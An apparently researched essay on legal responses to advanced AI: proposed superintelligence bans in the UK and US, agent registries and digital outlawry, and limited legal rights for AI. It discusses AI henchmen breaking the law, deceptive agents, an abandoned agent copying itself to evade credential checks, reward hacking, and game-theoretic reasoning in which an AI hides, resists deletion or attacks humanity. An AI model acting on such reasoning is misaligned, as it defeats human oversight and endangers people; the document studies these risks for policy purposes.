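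*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, but that the government said a ban was not the right approach. The government was considering narrower measures on national security, as *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) noted. The bill's second reading was scheduled for 13 November, although Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected the bill to make little further progress. It was probably not debated that day, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) still described the first Commons debate on the subject as forthcoming on 18 November.

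On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI development was at a tipping point and that humans must keep control. He proposed an international agreement on guardrails. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists guardrails that include independent checks on developers and prompt reporting of incidents, but no ban. Burnham hopes that the G20 group of large economies will sign the agreement in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

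In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Their press release introducing the bill, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, applied it only to systems that exceed human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The earlier wording would have permanently banned a sapient AI that reasoned only as well as a person, while the later wording would do so only if it could destroy or disempower humanity.

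According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. During the pause, companies could not train or modify these systems or release new ones. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve companies that broke the ban.

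Employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). According to the same report, the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, as Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the ban to be a priority from the first day. Her party's victory does not make a ban likely. The bills were still in committee in November and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce them again. President Trump, who could veto a new version, has ruled out even mandatory licensing of new models.

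The MIRI draft and both bills place duties on people, companies and states, but none includes a procedure for stopping an AI system that is already running outside anyone's control. ControlAI's text comes closest by requiring ministers to plan for a superintelligence already operating in Britain or abroad, but it doesn't specify what measures those plans should contain. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the American department could order a dangerous system disconnected or disabled. Such an order would work only if someone who received it could still carry it out.

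### Secret and foreign development

Chesterman objects that a ban would push some development underground or abroad. Andrea Miotti, founder of the pro-ban group ControlAI, acknowledges in Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* that a national law cannot stop another country from building superintelligence. His group's British bill exempts activities carried out wholly outside the country, so a company could escape it by moving an entire project abroad. To address this, the bill would require ministers to seek a worldwide treaty.

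Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but without global enforcement, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. These are rough guesses, but they help explain why the MIRI draft goes so far in dealing with outsiders. By these estimates, even an incomplete ban would gain some time, which might be worthwhile if researchers used it to make AI safer.

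Even a nearly universal treaty might not be enough. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The annotations to the AI treaty on the book's website compare creating a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, an AI ban would fail if even one country did what these four did.

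Secret development within the signatory states is a different problem. The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. A few researchers looking for a more efficient training method need far less equipment, so the MIRI draft relies more on informants and intelligence services to find them. The draft warns that monitoring will become harder the longer governments wait.

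### Lost benefits

A long halt could delay medical treatments, scientific discoveries and economic growth. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects the assumption that superintelligence is safest if nobody has it. In an essay that Gizmodo quotes, he argues for distributing it widely so that everyone can direct it. This might prevent one company or government from monopolising the technology, but it does not address the concern of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect that nobody would be able to direct it.

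Supporters of the MIRI draft reply that people could keep using existing AI and that the Coalition Technical Body could authorise larger training runs for narrow medical or safety purposes. This would preserve some of the benefits, but not those that depend on more capable general-purpose systems. Supporters can also argue that humanity could still enjoy the delayed benefits later but could not reverse extinction, although a patient who dies during the halt would never receive them. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how likely extinction is and how long it would take to make superintelligence safe, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

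### Abuse of power

The powers needed to enforce a ban could be used for other purposes. Under ControlAI's text, a minister could authorise inspectors to enter business premises without a judge's approval, and could order a company to stop work even if it had broken no rule. The text includes safeguards: inspectors could not enter private homes, an emergency order would lapse after six months unless the minister renewed it and gave Parliament reasons, and the offences would bind the government itself.

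The risk is greater internationally, because the MIRI draft begins with an Executive Council of two members, the United States and China. The council would decide unanimously whether a country had broken the rules and would review any military action afterwards. Neither member could easily be held to account, since a finding against it would seem to require its own vote. Other countries would need permission from the two to train larger models, and their facilities could be attacked if the two suspected them of cheating.

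Scher and colleagues argue that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because governments could use increasingly powerful AI for surveillance, propaganda and repression. But a treaty would not take existing AI away from governments that already use it this way, and it would give the two leading powers new grounds for inspecting everyone else. The text on the book's website spreads authority more widely, through a fifteen-member council that decides most questions by majority vote. No single country could block a finding against itself, but the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them.

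## The view that only registered, law-abiding agents should operate

Under a middle position, capable AI agents would stay legal, but each could operate only if it had legal duties and a named person or company responsible for it. Developers would have to build agents that refuse to break the law. Banks, hosting companies and other businesses would check a register before serving an agent.

### Duties without rights

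In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue for the duty on developers. They consider agents that could do anything a person can do at a computer, and do it as well as a human expert. Such agents could commit the many crimes that people commit using only a computer. A "law-following AI" would carry out its user's instructions unless they required it to break the law. An "AI henchman" would be just as loyal, but it would break the law whenever this served its user and it was likely to get away with it.

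Making users pay for their agents' wrongs would not be enough to get rid of henchmen, because it would give a henchman a reason to avoid only the wrongs that are easy to detect and trace. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that there may be a market for henchmen.

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to treat AI agents as "legal actors". The law would attribute an agent's actions to the agent itself and impose duties on it, without necessarily giving it any rights. The law already grants infants rights without duties, but it has much more rarely imposed duties without rights. Their historical example is slavery, which they reject as a model. They also wonder whether society could keep withholding rights from agents that had become important to the economy.

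O'Keefe and colleagues think that if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Current AI systems are closer to this imaginary knife than to a real one, because they can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability.

Most crimes require a mental state such as intent, which critics may say a machine cannot have. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a machine could have an intention without feeling anything, because an intention is largely a plan or disposition to bring something about. If philosophers never settle the matter, courts could use whichever test of intent best protects the public. On this view, an agent could owe duties if it is sapient, whether or not it is sentient.

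Giving an AI agent duties of its own, rather than only requiring its developer to make it behave, would let courts hold its user liable for its wrongs. The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs applies only if the employee has committed one. If software cannot legally do wrong, a court that extended this rule to AI agents would have nothing to hold the user liable for. Kolt (2026) observes in *Superintelligence and Law* that agents will in practice either comply with the law or break it, whatever their legal status. He describes a company founder whose unsupervised agents collect data from websites, borrow ideas from patents and write optimistic forecasts for investors. A human employee who did these things might have breached a contract, infringed a patent or committed fraud. If the agents had duties, a court could reach the same finding about them and hold the founder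 liable.

*Treaty-Following AI* applies the idea to agents that governments deploy, without making them legal actors. These agents would refuse any instruction that breached a chosen treaty, and international law would attribute whatever they did to the state that deployed them. A legislature could similarly close the gap in liability in domestic law by attributing an agent's acts directly to its user, instead of giving the agent its own duties.

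### What an agent must refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues care most about agents obeying core criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. They do not want agents to obey every law. They would probably let an agent take some legal risks, because the law is often unclear and legal systems need some disobedience to develop.

They think the case is strongest in government. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, but a government staffed by AI henchmen would meet much less resistance. Victims might also have no remedy, since legal immunities often protect the state and its officials from lawsuits.

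An agent that refuses unlawful orders has to work out which orders are unlawful. If it relied on its own reading of the law, it might reach conclusions that no court would accept. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but it would have to ignore the possibility of bribing the judge, hiding the evidence or obtaining a presidential pardon. Prediction would also help little with rules that bind the executive but rarely come before a court. And if every agent followed the courts, a single judge's mistake could change how all of them behave at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges should hear such disputes first.

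### Securing compliance

Once an agent is in use, the law could penalise the people who developed or used it. Courts could treat the use of a henchman as negligence in itself, and legislatures could fine a henchman's developer even if the henchman had harmed nobody. Anyone a henchman talked into a bad contract could cancel it. Some legislators have proposed similar rules, including a 2025 Rhode Island bill, H 5224, which would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries if the model's conduct would count as negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime in an adult human.

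O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that penalties after the event would be enough when the stakes are high. Investigators may not notice what a deceptive agent has done, victims may be unable to prove that it caused their losses, and the company responsible may be unable to pay. They therefore propose testing AI agents used by government before deployment and permitting only those that reach a minimum score. They are less certain about requiring approval for private companies' agents, because this could hold back innovation and restrict personal freedom. A milder rule would require developers to disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so.

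Someone would have to decide how many failures a passing score allows. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's early 2025 results for GPT-4.5. The model refused between 85 and 99 percent of the requests that broke its rules, but it complied with only 71 to 85 percent of acceptable requests, so stricter refusal might have made it less useful. These results are old, and they concern a company's rules for answering requests, not an agent's obedience to statutes during a long task. But an agent that faced thousands of such decisions a day would break the law often even if it failed only 1 percent of the time.

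### How a registry would work

A registry could limit the damage when an agent's training fails. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed design called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Contract law lets people with conflicting interests deal with each other by settling who is responsible for what, and the design would do the same for agents rather than try to make them good.

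A person or company would first register the agent. The entry would link the agent to that person or company, although the public version would not show names. Blycha and colleagues do not want AI companies to run the registry, because the companies would then be administering rules that apply to themselves.

The responsible person would also approve a mandate, a legal document that sets out what the agent may do. It might include a spending limit and a list of approved trading partners. Each rule could be written both in ordinary legal language and in a form a computer can apply.

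The agent would then receive a time-limited digital credential that other businesses could verify. If it created a helper or copied itself, the new agent would need its own entry and a credential no broader than its parent's. A copy made without permission would have no credential of its own.

Before each act with legal consequences, software separate from the agent would check the act against the mandate, then allow it, block it or refer it to the responsible person. The business on the other side would also check the credential. These checks would catch only what the mandate covers. For example, a spending limit and a list of approved partners would not stop an agent from misleading customers about prices. Blycha and colleagues would have a second program assess such conduct against a standard written in ordinary language, which brings back some of the uncertainty that fixed rules avoid.

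The responsible person could revoke the agent's authority at any time. A breach of the mandate or unauthorised copying could also trigger revocation. The system would notify the agent's own checking software and the businesses it deals with, and cancel the credentials of every helper further down the chain. If a sudden stop would cause serious losses, the system could reduce the agent's permissions instead.

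Fast notice matters because a person can be bound by a human agent's dealings even after the agent's authority ends. In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man held someone out as his agent and then became insane, which ended the agent's authority. He was still bound by the agent's later dealings with a trader who did not know of his insanity. The owner of an AI agent could face the same problem many times over in the seconds between revoking its authority and telling everyone it trades with. The registry would shorten this interval and record its length. Legislators would still have to decide whether an entry in the register counts as notice to businesses that have no contract with the owner.

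### An abandoned agent tries to rent a server

Suppose a small retailer registers an agent to run its website and authorises it to rent servers. The retailer goes out of business, and nobody switches the agent off. Its current server is paid for until the end of the month, so the agent looks for another and presents its credential to a hosting company.

If the credential has not expired or been revoked, the hosting company will accept the agent and bill a business that no longer exists. Once the credential expires, the hosting company's software will refuse the agent automatically, even if nobody there knows what happened to the retailer. The agent might send a copy of itself to try again, but the copy would have no credential of its own, and a duplicate of the old one would also have expired.

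How long the credential lasts is therefore important. With a one-year credential, an abandoned agent could go on renting servers for months. A one-day credential would soon expire, but every responsible owner would have to renew it daily. Owners might automate the renewals, and then an abandoned agent's credential could go on being renewed too.

The refusal also leaves the agent running on its old server until the end of the month. Revocation can be linked to technical controls that stop the program itself. The chip company NVIDIA claims that one of its hardware designs can isolate an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted environment, but this would work only on machines that have the hardware.

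The design is largely untested. In late 2026, Blycha and colleagues were running supercomputer simulations to compare the harm agents cause with and without these controls, but they had not yet published the results. They had also left the details of the protocols to future work on standards.

### Digital outlaws

Checking the register costs a business money, and refusing an agent loses it a customer. Leibo and colleagues, researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, describe a system that would penalise those who served a forbidden agent anyway. An agent would need a registration certificate to take part in the economy and would lose it for breaking the rules. Other agents would then have to refuse it service or risk sanctions. The system could also encourage others to seize the agent's assets by exempting those who did so from liability. They call such an agent a digital outlaw, after the medieval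 sanction of outlawry.

Companies that supply AI models could enforce this rule more effectively than most others. Many agents depend on a large model that another company runs. Few companies can afford to train such models, so regulators would have few to supervise. Each supplier could check an agent's credential and a list of sanctioned agents before letting it use the model. Losing access to models would stop an agent sooner than losing its bank account, because it needs a model to plan each step.

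Leibo and colleagues also consider spreading the penalty more widely. A new agent might need a supervisor and an organisation willing to vouch for it. Both would face consequences if it caused harm, which would give them a reason to watch the agent and report what it did. This would also make it harder for a sanctioned agent to start again through a copy, since someone would have to vouch for the copy. But some of those penalised might have had no realistic way to prevent the harm.

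The two designs differ over agents without an owner. Blycha and colleagues would keep them out of the lawful economy. Leibo and colleagues think requiring a human sponsor is not enough, because owners die or hide behind anonymous companies. They would consider letting an agent register in its own right, depending partly on whether it had the money to pay for any damage. Excluding all ownerless agents is simpler, but it could end services that people rely on. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that people trust to settle disputes and that keeps doing so after its owner dies.

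Outlawry could be hard to impose on an agent that has become essential. If the agent directs payments or runs a supply chain, removing it from the register would hurt everyone who depends on it, and regulators might hesitate as they do with a bank that is too big to fail. If others could seize an outlaw's assets, they would also profit when the registrar outlawed an agent by mistake. The owner of a wrongly sanctioned agent would need some way to appeal, as medieval outlaws had.

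### Agents outside the system

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their design does less good when fewer participants register, and they expect it to reduce harm in proportion to the share of agents registered. This is probably optimistic, because a fraudster has less reason to register an agent than an honest business does. If 90 percent of agents were registered, the other 10 percent might still cause most of the harm.

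A registry can put pressure on an agent only if the agent needs something from businesses that check registration. Someone could download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run an agent on their own computer. That agent would not need a hosting company or a model supplier. It might still need a bank account, but an agent built to spread propaganda or damage computers could do without one. Other agents could use businesses in countries that do not require checks. Leibo and colleagues themselves expect that some outlaws would move into the informal economy.

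Checking agents' credentials against a registry would not stop an agent that breaks into a computer without presenting any. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, the complaint includes allegations that agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, partly through impersonation and stolen credentials. A stolen credential might have passed a registry check. California also knew whom to sue without a registry.

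O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could design AI chips that run an agent only if an approved body has certified it as law-following. This could control some agents running on private machines. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could supervise these companies more easily than they could supervise every user. But chips already in use would have no such restriction and might last for years.

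Registration would also burden law-abiding companies. A company that admits only registered agents has to register every helper its own agents create. If it misses some, it must either reject their work or let unregistered agents in. Blycha and colleagues warn that letting them in would defeat the purpose of the rule.

### Registration in law and in practice

The economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh have suggested requiring certain AI systems to register as legal persons, an idea that Leibo and colleagues support. Blycha and colleagues propose that governments create a register by extending their existing digital identity laws, though both ideas are academic proposals rather than bills.

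President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, does not require registration. Its only provision on the conduct of agents already in use directs prosecutors to prioritise existing crimes, such as using AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. Its section on testing advanced models states that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing of new models. Blycha and colleagues argue that their register would not be such a licence, because it would apply to whoever deploys an agent and not to the model's developer. They also think that companies could adopt it by contract, without new law.

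Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that banks have no agreed way to verify an agent or establish what the customer authorised, and that it is unclear who is liable when something goes wrong. In July 2026, a payments association in Asia also found that the region had no agreed standard for who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions. Banks that cannot tell a customer's authorised agent from any other have little choice but to block them all, so they have a commercial reason to support a register even if no legislature requires one.

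## The view that some AI systems should have limited legal rights

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider a "specific legal status" for robots. The most advanced might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused and perhaps able to make decisions and deal with others in their own right. The purpose was to close the responsibility gap that opens when a robot hurts someone in a way nobody foresaw, since the victim could at least sue the electronic person.

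The proposal divided Europe, according to a Politico headline from April 2018, and it did not become law. Chesterman dismisses both the proposal and the robot Sophia's citizenship as publicity stunts. That seems harsh on the proposal, which addressed a real problem, though it would have let a maker blame a robot with no money.

Some scholars looked to Roman law for a way to give such a robot money. A Roman slave was not a legal person, but his master could let him trade with a fund called the *peculium*. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo calls this a sort of "proto-limited liability company". Chesterman replies that a legislature can create such a structure today without borrowing from the law of slavery. A robot with a fund could pay its victims, and more recent work adds that an AI with property would also have something to lose.

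### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that a few economic rights for capable AI systems would make people safer. They would prefer the law to delay such systems until developers can make them reliably safe, but they doubt a prohibition would work worldwide. They propose these rights in case somebody builds the systems anyway.

The argument concerns an AI that can predict what others will do and whose goals conflict with people's, whether or not it feels anything. The AI is moderately powerful, meaning that it might escape or defeat human control but would run a real risk in trying.

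Humans and the AI can each either attack the other or leave it alone and pursue their own goals. Humans can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or forcing it to work entirely for them, and the AI can attack by permanently disempowering or destroying humanity. The scores below represent how well each side achieves its goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
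| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AI scores 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it scores 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. So both attack and score 1,000, although each would have scored 3,000 if both had held back.

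The scores assume that a successful attacker gains the resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that striking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein point out that standard models of conflict between great powers are much the same. They concede that other games might fit, including one in which each side attacks only if it expects the other to. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, but that choice may overstate the need for rights.

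Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down if they can. No fine is worse than being shut down for an agent with a goal to pursue.

A right not to be deleted would do little better on its own. Suppose the law forbids humans to delete the AI but lets them make it work for them full time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this moves 1,500 points from humans to an AI that submits, leaving humans with 3,500 and the AI with 1,500. The AI would now rather obey than fight, because fighting brings it only 1,000. Humans would rather exploit the AI than leave it alone, because leaving it alone brings them only 3,000.

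This peace is fragile. Oddly, it would end if humans left the AI alone, because the AI could still gain 5,000 by attacking. It also depends on the exact scores. The transfer has to be more than 1,000 or the AI will fight, and it has to leave humans with more than 3,000 or they will stop exploiting the AI. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could meet both conditions.

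The AI would also have little reason to believe the promise, because humans would lose whatever the AI gained from the right. If humans expected the AI to grow stronger, they would be tempted to break the promise while they still could.

### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems three rights that companies already have. An AI could make contracts, own property and sue people who wrongfully damaged it or its property.

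A contract not to fight would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract for an ordinary sale. Suppose an AI offers to design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without an enforceable contract, a party that takes what the other provides and gives nothing back scores 5, and the other scores 0. If both kept their word, each would score 3, but since each expects the other to cheat, they make no deal and each scores 1. If a court will enforce the contract, a party that cheats scores only 2, so both keep their word and score 3.

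Each sale earns each side three points, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack can happen only once and ends all trade, while the two sides can go on trading indefinitely. After 1,667 sales each has 5,001 points, more than it could have won by force.

The right to contract depends on the other two. An AI would gain nothing from a sale if the government could confiscate the payment, and if people were free to destroy AI systems, their offers would amount to threats. Kolt expects agents to buy data for their users and perhaps to seek a refund in court if the data never arrives. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, an agent could do this for itself and keep what it earned.

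They would deny an AI the right to copy itself or improve its own abilities, because either could suddenly make it much more powerful. They would also deny it a general right to privacy, because it could use privacy to conceal new abilities. They take no firm position on political rights. The law could make the economic rights conditional on duties, such as recording how the AI uses computing power and cooperating with monitoring. Fines could then deter the AI, because it would have money and future business to lose.

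### What this means for a ban

Salib and Goldstein do not apply their game to the enforcement of a prohibition, but it implies that enforcement could give a sapient AI reason to hide or resist. Suppose the law requires officials to destroy any sapient AI they discover. If such an AI already exists and has goals, it could no longer pursue them once discovered. It might avoid that by hiding. If it resisted and failed, it would be no worse off than if it had surrendered. The law would have no heavier penalty to discourage it from deceiving people, breaking into other computers or hurting anyone who tried to stop it.

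Owners can already delete an AI system at will, but they keep systems that are useful to them, which gives an AI that wants to keep running a reason to be useful. A ban removes that reason. It also gives the system's builders a motive to help it hide, since they could go to prison if officials found it.

Outlawry has a related weakness. In the old anecdote, it worked on the King of Spain only because he had debts to collect in England. An agent that can never own anything or sue anyone has much less to lose, so a legislature wanting to threaten AI agents with outlawry might first have to give them some rights.

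Supporters of a ban can reply that it aims to stop people from building such systems, and that if none are built, none will have a reason to hide. How serious the problem is therefore depends on how often the ban fails. A legislature could also offer an illegal AI a better alternative to hiding, such as a promise to store its weights if it gives itself up, but this would appeal to the AI only if it expected someone to run it again.

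### Would an AI prefer to trade?

The argument assumes that an AI weighs the consequences of its actions. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that even systems from 2023 and 2024 had some of the necessary abilities. One made advanced items in the video game *Minecraft* that required more than 60 intermediate products, and GPT-4 did better than people on most tests of understanding what others believe. These results show planning and prediction, but they do not show that the risk of losing money would change an AI's behaviour over months or years. A penalty would also fail if it applied to one copy of an AI while another copy kept pursuing the same goals.

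The AI must also want something it can buy. Training can produce strange goals. In one case, developers rewarded an AI for hitting balloons along the course of a boat race, and it learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same few balloons repeatedly. Even an AI with a goal like that might want more computing power to pursue it, so property could matter to most AI systems. But an AI would gain little from trade if it wanted to harm people, or if it wanted to finish a single task next week and had no use for years of income.

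How much the AI cares about the future matters more than Salib and Goldstein allow. In arriving at 1,667 sales, they count a sale years from now as worth as much as one today. They say that discounting later sales would generally just mean more were needed. But if each sale is worth 1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300 points, and an attack is always better.

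With their scores, trading can be better for an AI than attacking only if the AI discounts future gains by less than 0.06 percent per sale. At one sale a day, that is about 20 percent a year, and a patient AI's discount rate could easily be lower. An AI that saw a 50 percent chance each year of its developer replacing it would do better to attack.

The AI also has to expect humans to keep their word. Rights make peace possible, but if each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still the best choice for both. The more trade the AI expects, the less trust it needs. If it expects 1,667 sales, trading beats attacking by a single point, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a human attack would be enough to make it strike first. If it expects 2,000 sales, it could tolerate almost an even chance of attack.

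There is some reason for trust. Foreign companies cannot vote, but governments rarely tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because such taxes would drive away trade. But Salib and Goldstein also give the counterexample of Edward I of England, who they say expelled the country's Jews when his loans from them came due.

They also expect that if AI systems did something terrible, humans would unite against them and the rights would not stop this. They say this to reassure people who fear that granting rights could not be undone, but it also gives an AI reason to doubt that its rights will last, because it could lose everything over another AI's crime even if it had honoured every contract.

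Trade seems to reduce violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In an experiment in Israel, researchers gave randomly chosen people the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and those people became more likely to vote for peace. Countries whose economies depend on each other also fight less often. All of this evidence concerns dealings between humans, who have similar abilities.

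### If the AI is much stronger

An AI might outperform people at every task and still find it worthwhile to employ them. Economists call the reason comparative advantage. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, while an accountant would charge $300 to do them. The lawyer is quicker, but she would lose $500 of legal work to save $300, so she hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its limited supply of chips for work it valued more.

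This depends on which resource the AI is short of. People do not need AI chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can employ people without giving up any. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Comparative advantage shows only that hiring people is better than not dealing with them. A lawyer who hires an accountant cannot take the accountant's house, but a sufficiently powerful AI could take the land and energy people use, and it might do so if it valued them more than people's work.

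War destroys resources, which is another reason for peace. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war between humans and an AI would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both could do better by agreeing to split the resources. But if the AI's chance of winning rose to 95 percent, it could expect 76 percent from a war and would reject any agreement that left humans with more than 24 percent. An AI that was certain to win without destroying anything would have no reason to agree to anything. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that strong.

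Rights might even help an AI become that strong, since it could spend its earnings on computing power. To prevent this, the law could forbid an AI to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve itself without human oversight, with penalties much larger than the immediate harm. Humans could also prepare ways to deter an attack, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency.

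Rights might give an AI a reason to obey a rule against secret self-improvement, but the rule, like a ban, would still need inspectors who can detect violations.

### Deletion and the case for a hearing

The moral argument for limited rights is that if an AI matters morally, deleting it to enforce a law resembles an execution, which normally requires a trial. This argument does not depend on whether those rights make people safer.

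Philosophers disagree about what makes a being matter in this way. Some think it must be able to feel pleasure or pain, which would mean that deleting an AI that could feel neither does not wrong it, however intelligent it is. Others think that any conscious experience is enough. A third group thinks that frustrating a being's goals can harm it whether or not it feels anything, so on their view a sapient AI would matter even if it were not sentient.

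The answer affects which kind of legal person an AI could be. Alexander and colleagues distinguish two mutually exclusive categories, the fictional personhood of companies and the legal identity of human beings. The law can abolish a fictional person, but legal identity automatically brings basic rights, including the right to life, due process and freedom from slavery.

Alexander and colleagues draw the distinction because they think that treating some humanlike machines as objects could make the law incoherent. The distinction also determines what a state could do to an AI it wanted to remove. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose are closer to a company's. They write that because these rights are granted for safety, overriding them for safety has "lower moral stakes". A state could dissolve an AI with these rights much as it dissolves a company. But if the AI had legal identity, a law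 that ordered its deletion merely because it existed would violate its right to life.

Officials can stop an AI without destroying it, which makes deletion different from execution. They could halt every instance they found and keep the weights and each instance's saved memory. So even in an emergency, they could stop the system first and hold a hearing before erasing anything.

The hearing would need to establish that officials had the right system and that the ban applied to it. It could also consider any serious evidence that the system might suffer, and whether storing it permanently would protect the public as effectively as deleting it. A halted system could not speak for itself, so the court might appoint a human guardian, much as New Zealand law provides guardians for the Whanganui River. Even medieval outlawry required officials to call for the defendant at five county courts.

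Under present law, the hearing would concern only people's rights. ControlAI's British bill, for example, would have the court order a system's destruction after convicting its developer. Other people might also have an interest in the outcome. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that has spent decades talking to an AI trained on a dead relative's diaries and messages, and has come to think of it as an ancestor. Deleting it would be a loss to them even if the AI felt nothing.

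A hearing has risks. As long as the weights exist, someone could steal them or run them again, which a ban on possession is meant to prevent. To question the AI, the court would have to run it, and a superintelligence might manipulate the judges. The case for immediate deletion is therefore strongest for a superintelligence, and much weaker for an AI that is about as capable as a person and has all its copies in a secure building.

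Salib and Goldstein think that protecting AI systems with no moral claim would be "costly, but not disastrous", while denying protection to systems that have one could be a moral catastrophe. But the first mistake could also be disastrous if the protected system were dangerous. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that legislators would grant rights for moral reasons alone, since decades of campaigning for animals have not ended factory farming.

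### Reasons to wait

Chesterman rejects both arguments for now. On the practical one, he thinks traceable software and financial security from the people behind it would be enough. If an AI system needed a separate legal structure, people could set up a company for it under the usual rules.

This is a good answer to the European Parliament, which was mainly concerned with liability. It does less to answer Salib and Goldstein, who worry about an AI that humans cannot reliably control and that has no reason to avoid violence. A company owned by other people would not give the AI such a reason. Chesterman's concern that makers would use AI persons to escape blame is easier to address, because a legislature could keep the maker liable as well as the AI.

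He argues against the moral case on the grounds that machines only simulate feelings, and that granting them rights now would "mistake eloquence for experience". He would wait until a system demonstrably experienced the world, felt obligation and could explain its actions. There is no agreed test for experience or a sense of obligation, so a sentient machine might never meet this standard.

Without waiting for such proof, officials could follow a rule of halting a system before erasing it, since the rule would not make the AI a person. Chesterman himself suggests that laws might prohibit the wanton destruction of robots that people become attached to, much as cruelty laws protect animals, though the purpose would be to protect people's feelings.

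The two sides also disagree about timing. Chesterman warns that granting personhood in anticipation of conscious machines could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have economic rights as soon as they can benefit from using them, and before they become dangerous. Granting these rights while humans could still withhold them by force would be better evidence of good faith than conceding them to an AI that already posed a threat. Waiting for proof of consciousness would lose that advantage, and their argument doesn't depend on AI systems being conscious.

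## Can a forbidden system be defined and found before it runs?

To enforce a ban in time, inspectors need a definition they can apply before anyone switches a system on. Legislators could define a forbidden system by the harm it might do, the kind of mind it has, its performance on tests, or what went into making it. Their choice determines what a prosecutor has to prove and how early the evidence can exist.

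### Defining it by outcome

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as any AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A prosecutor would have to prove that a particular system could do something no system has ever done. Expert witnesses could argue about this indefinitely, and the only conclusive evidence would be the destruction itself.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, objects that a ban defined by outcome cannot take effect until after the damage. The objection is a little unfair to the MIRI wording, because "could" allows a court to act on a prediction. But nobody has a reliable way to make that prediction. If a developer produced a persuasive safety report, a jury would probably acquit, even if the system was lethal.

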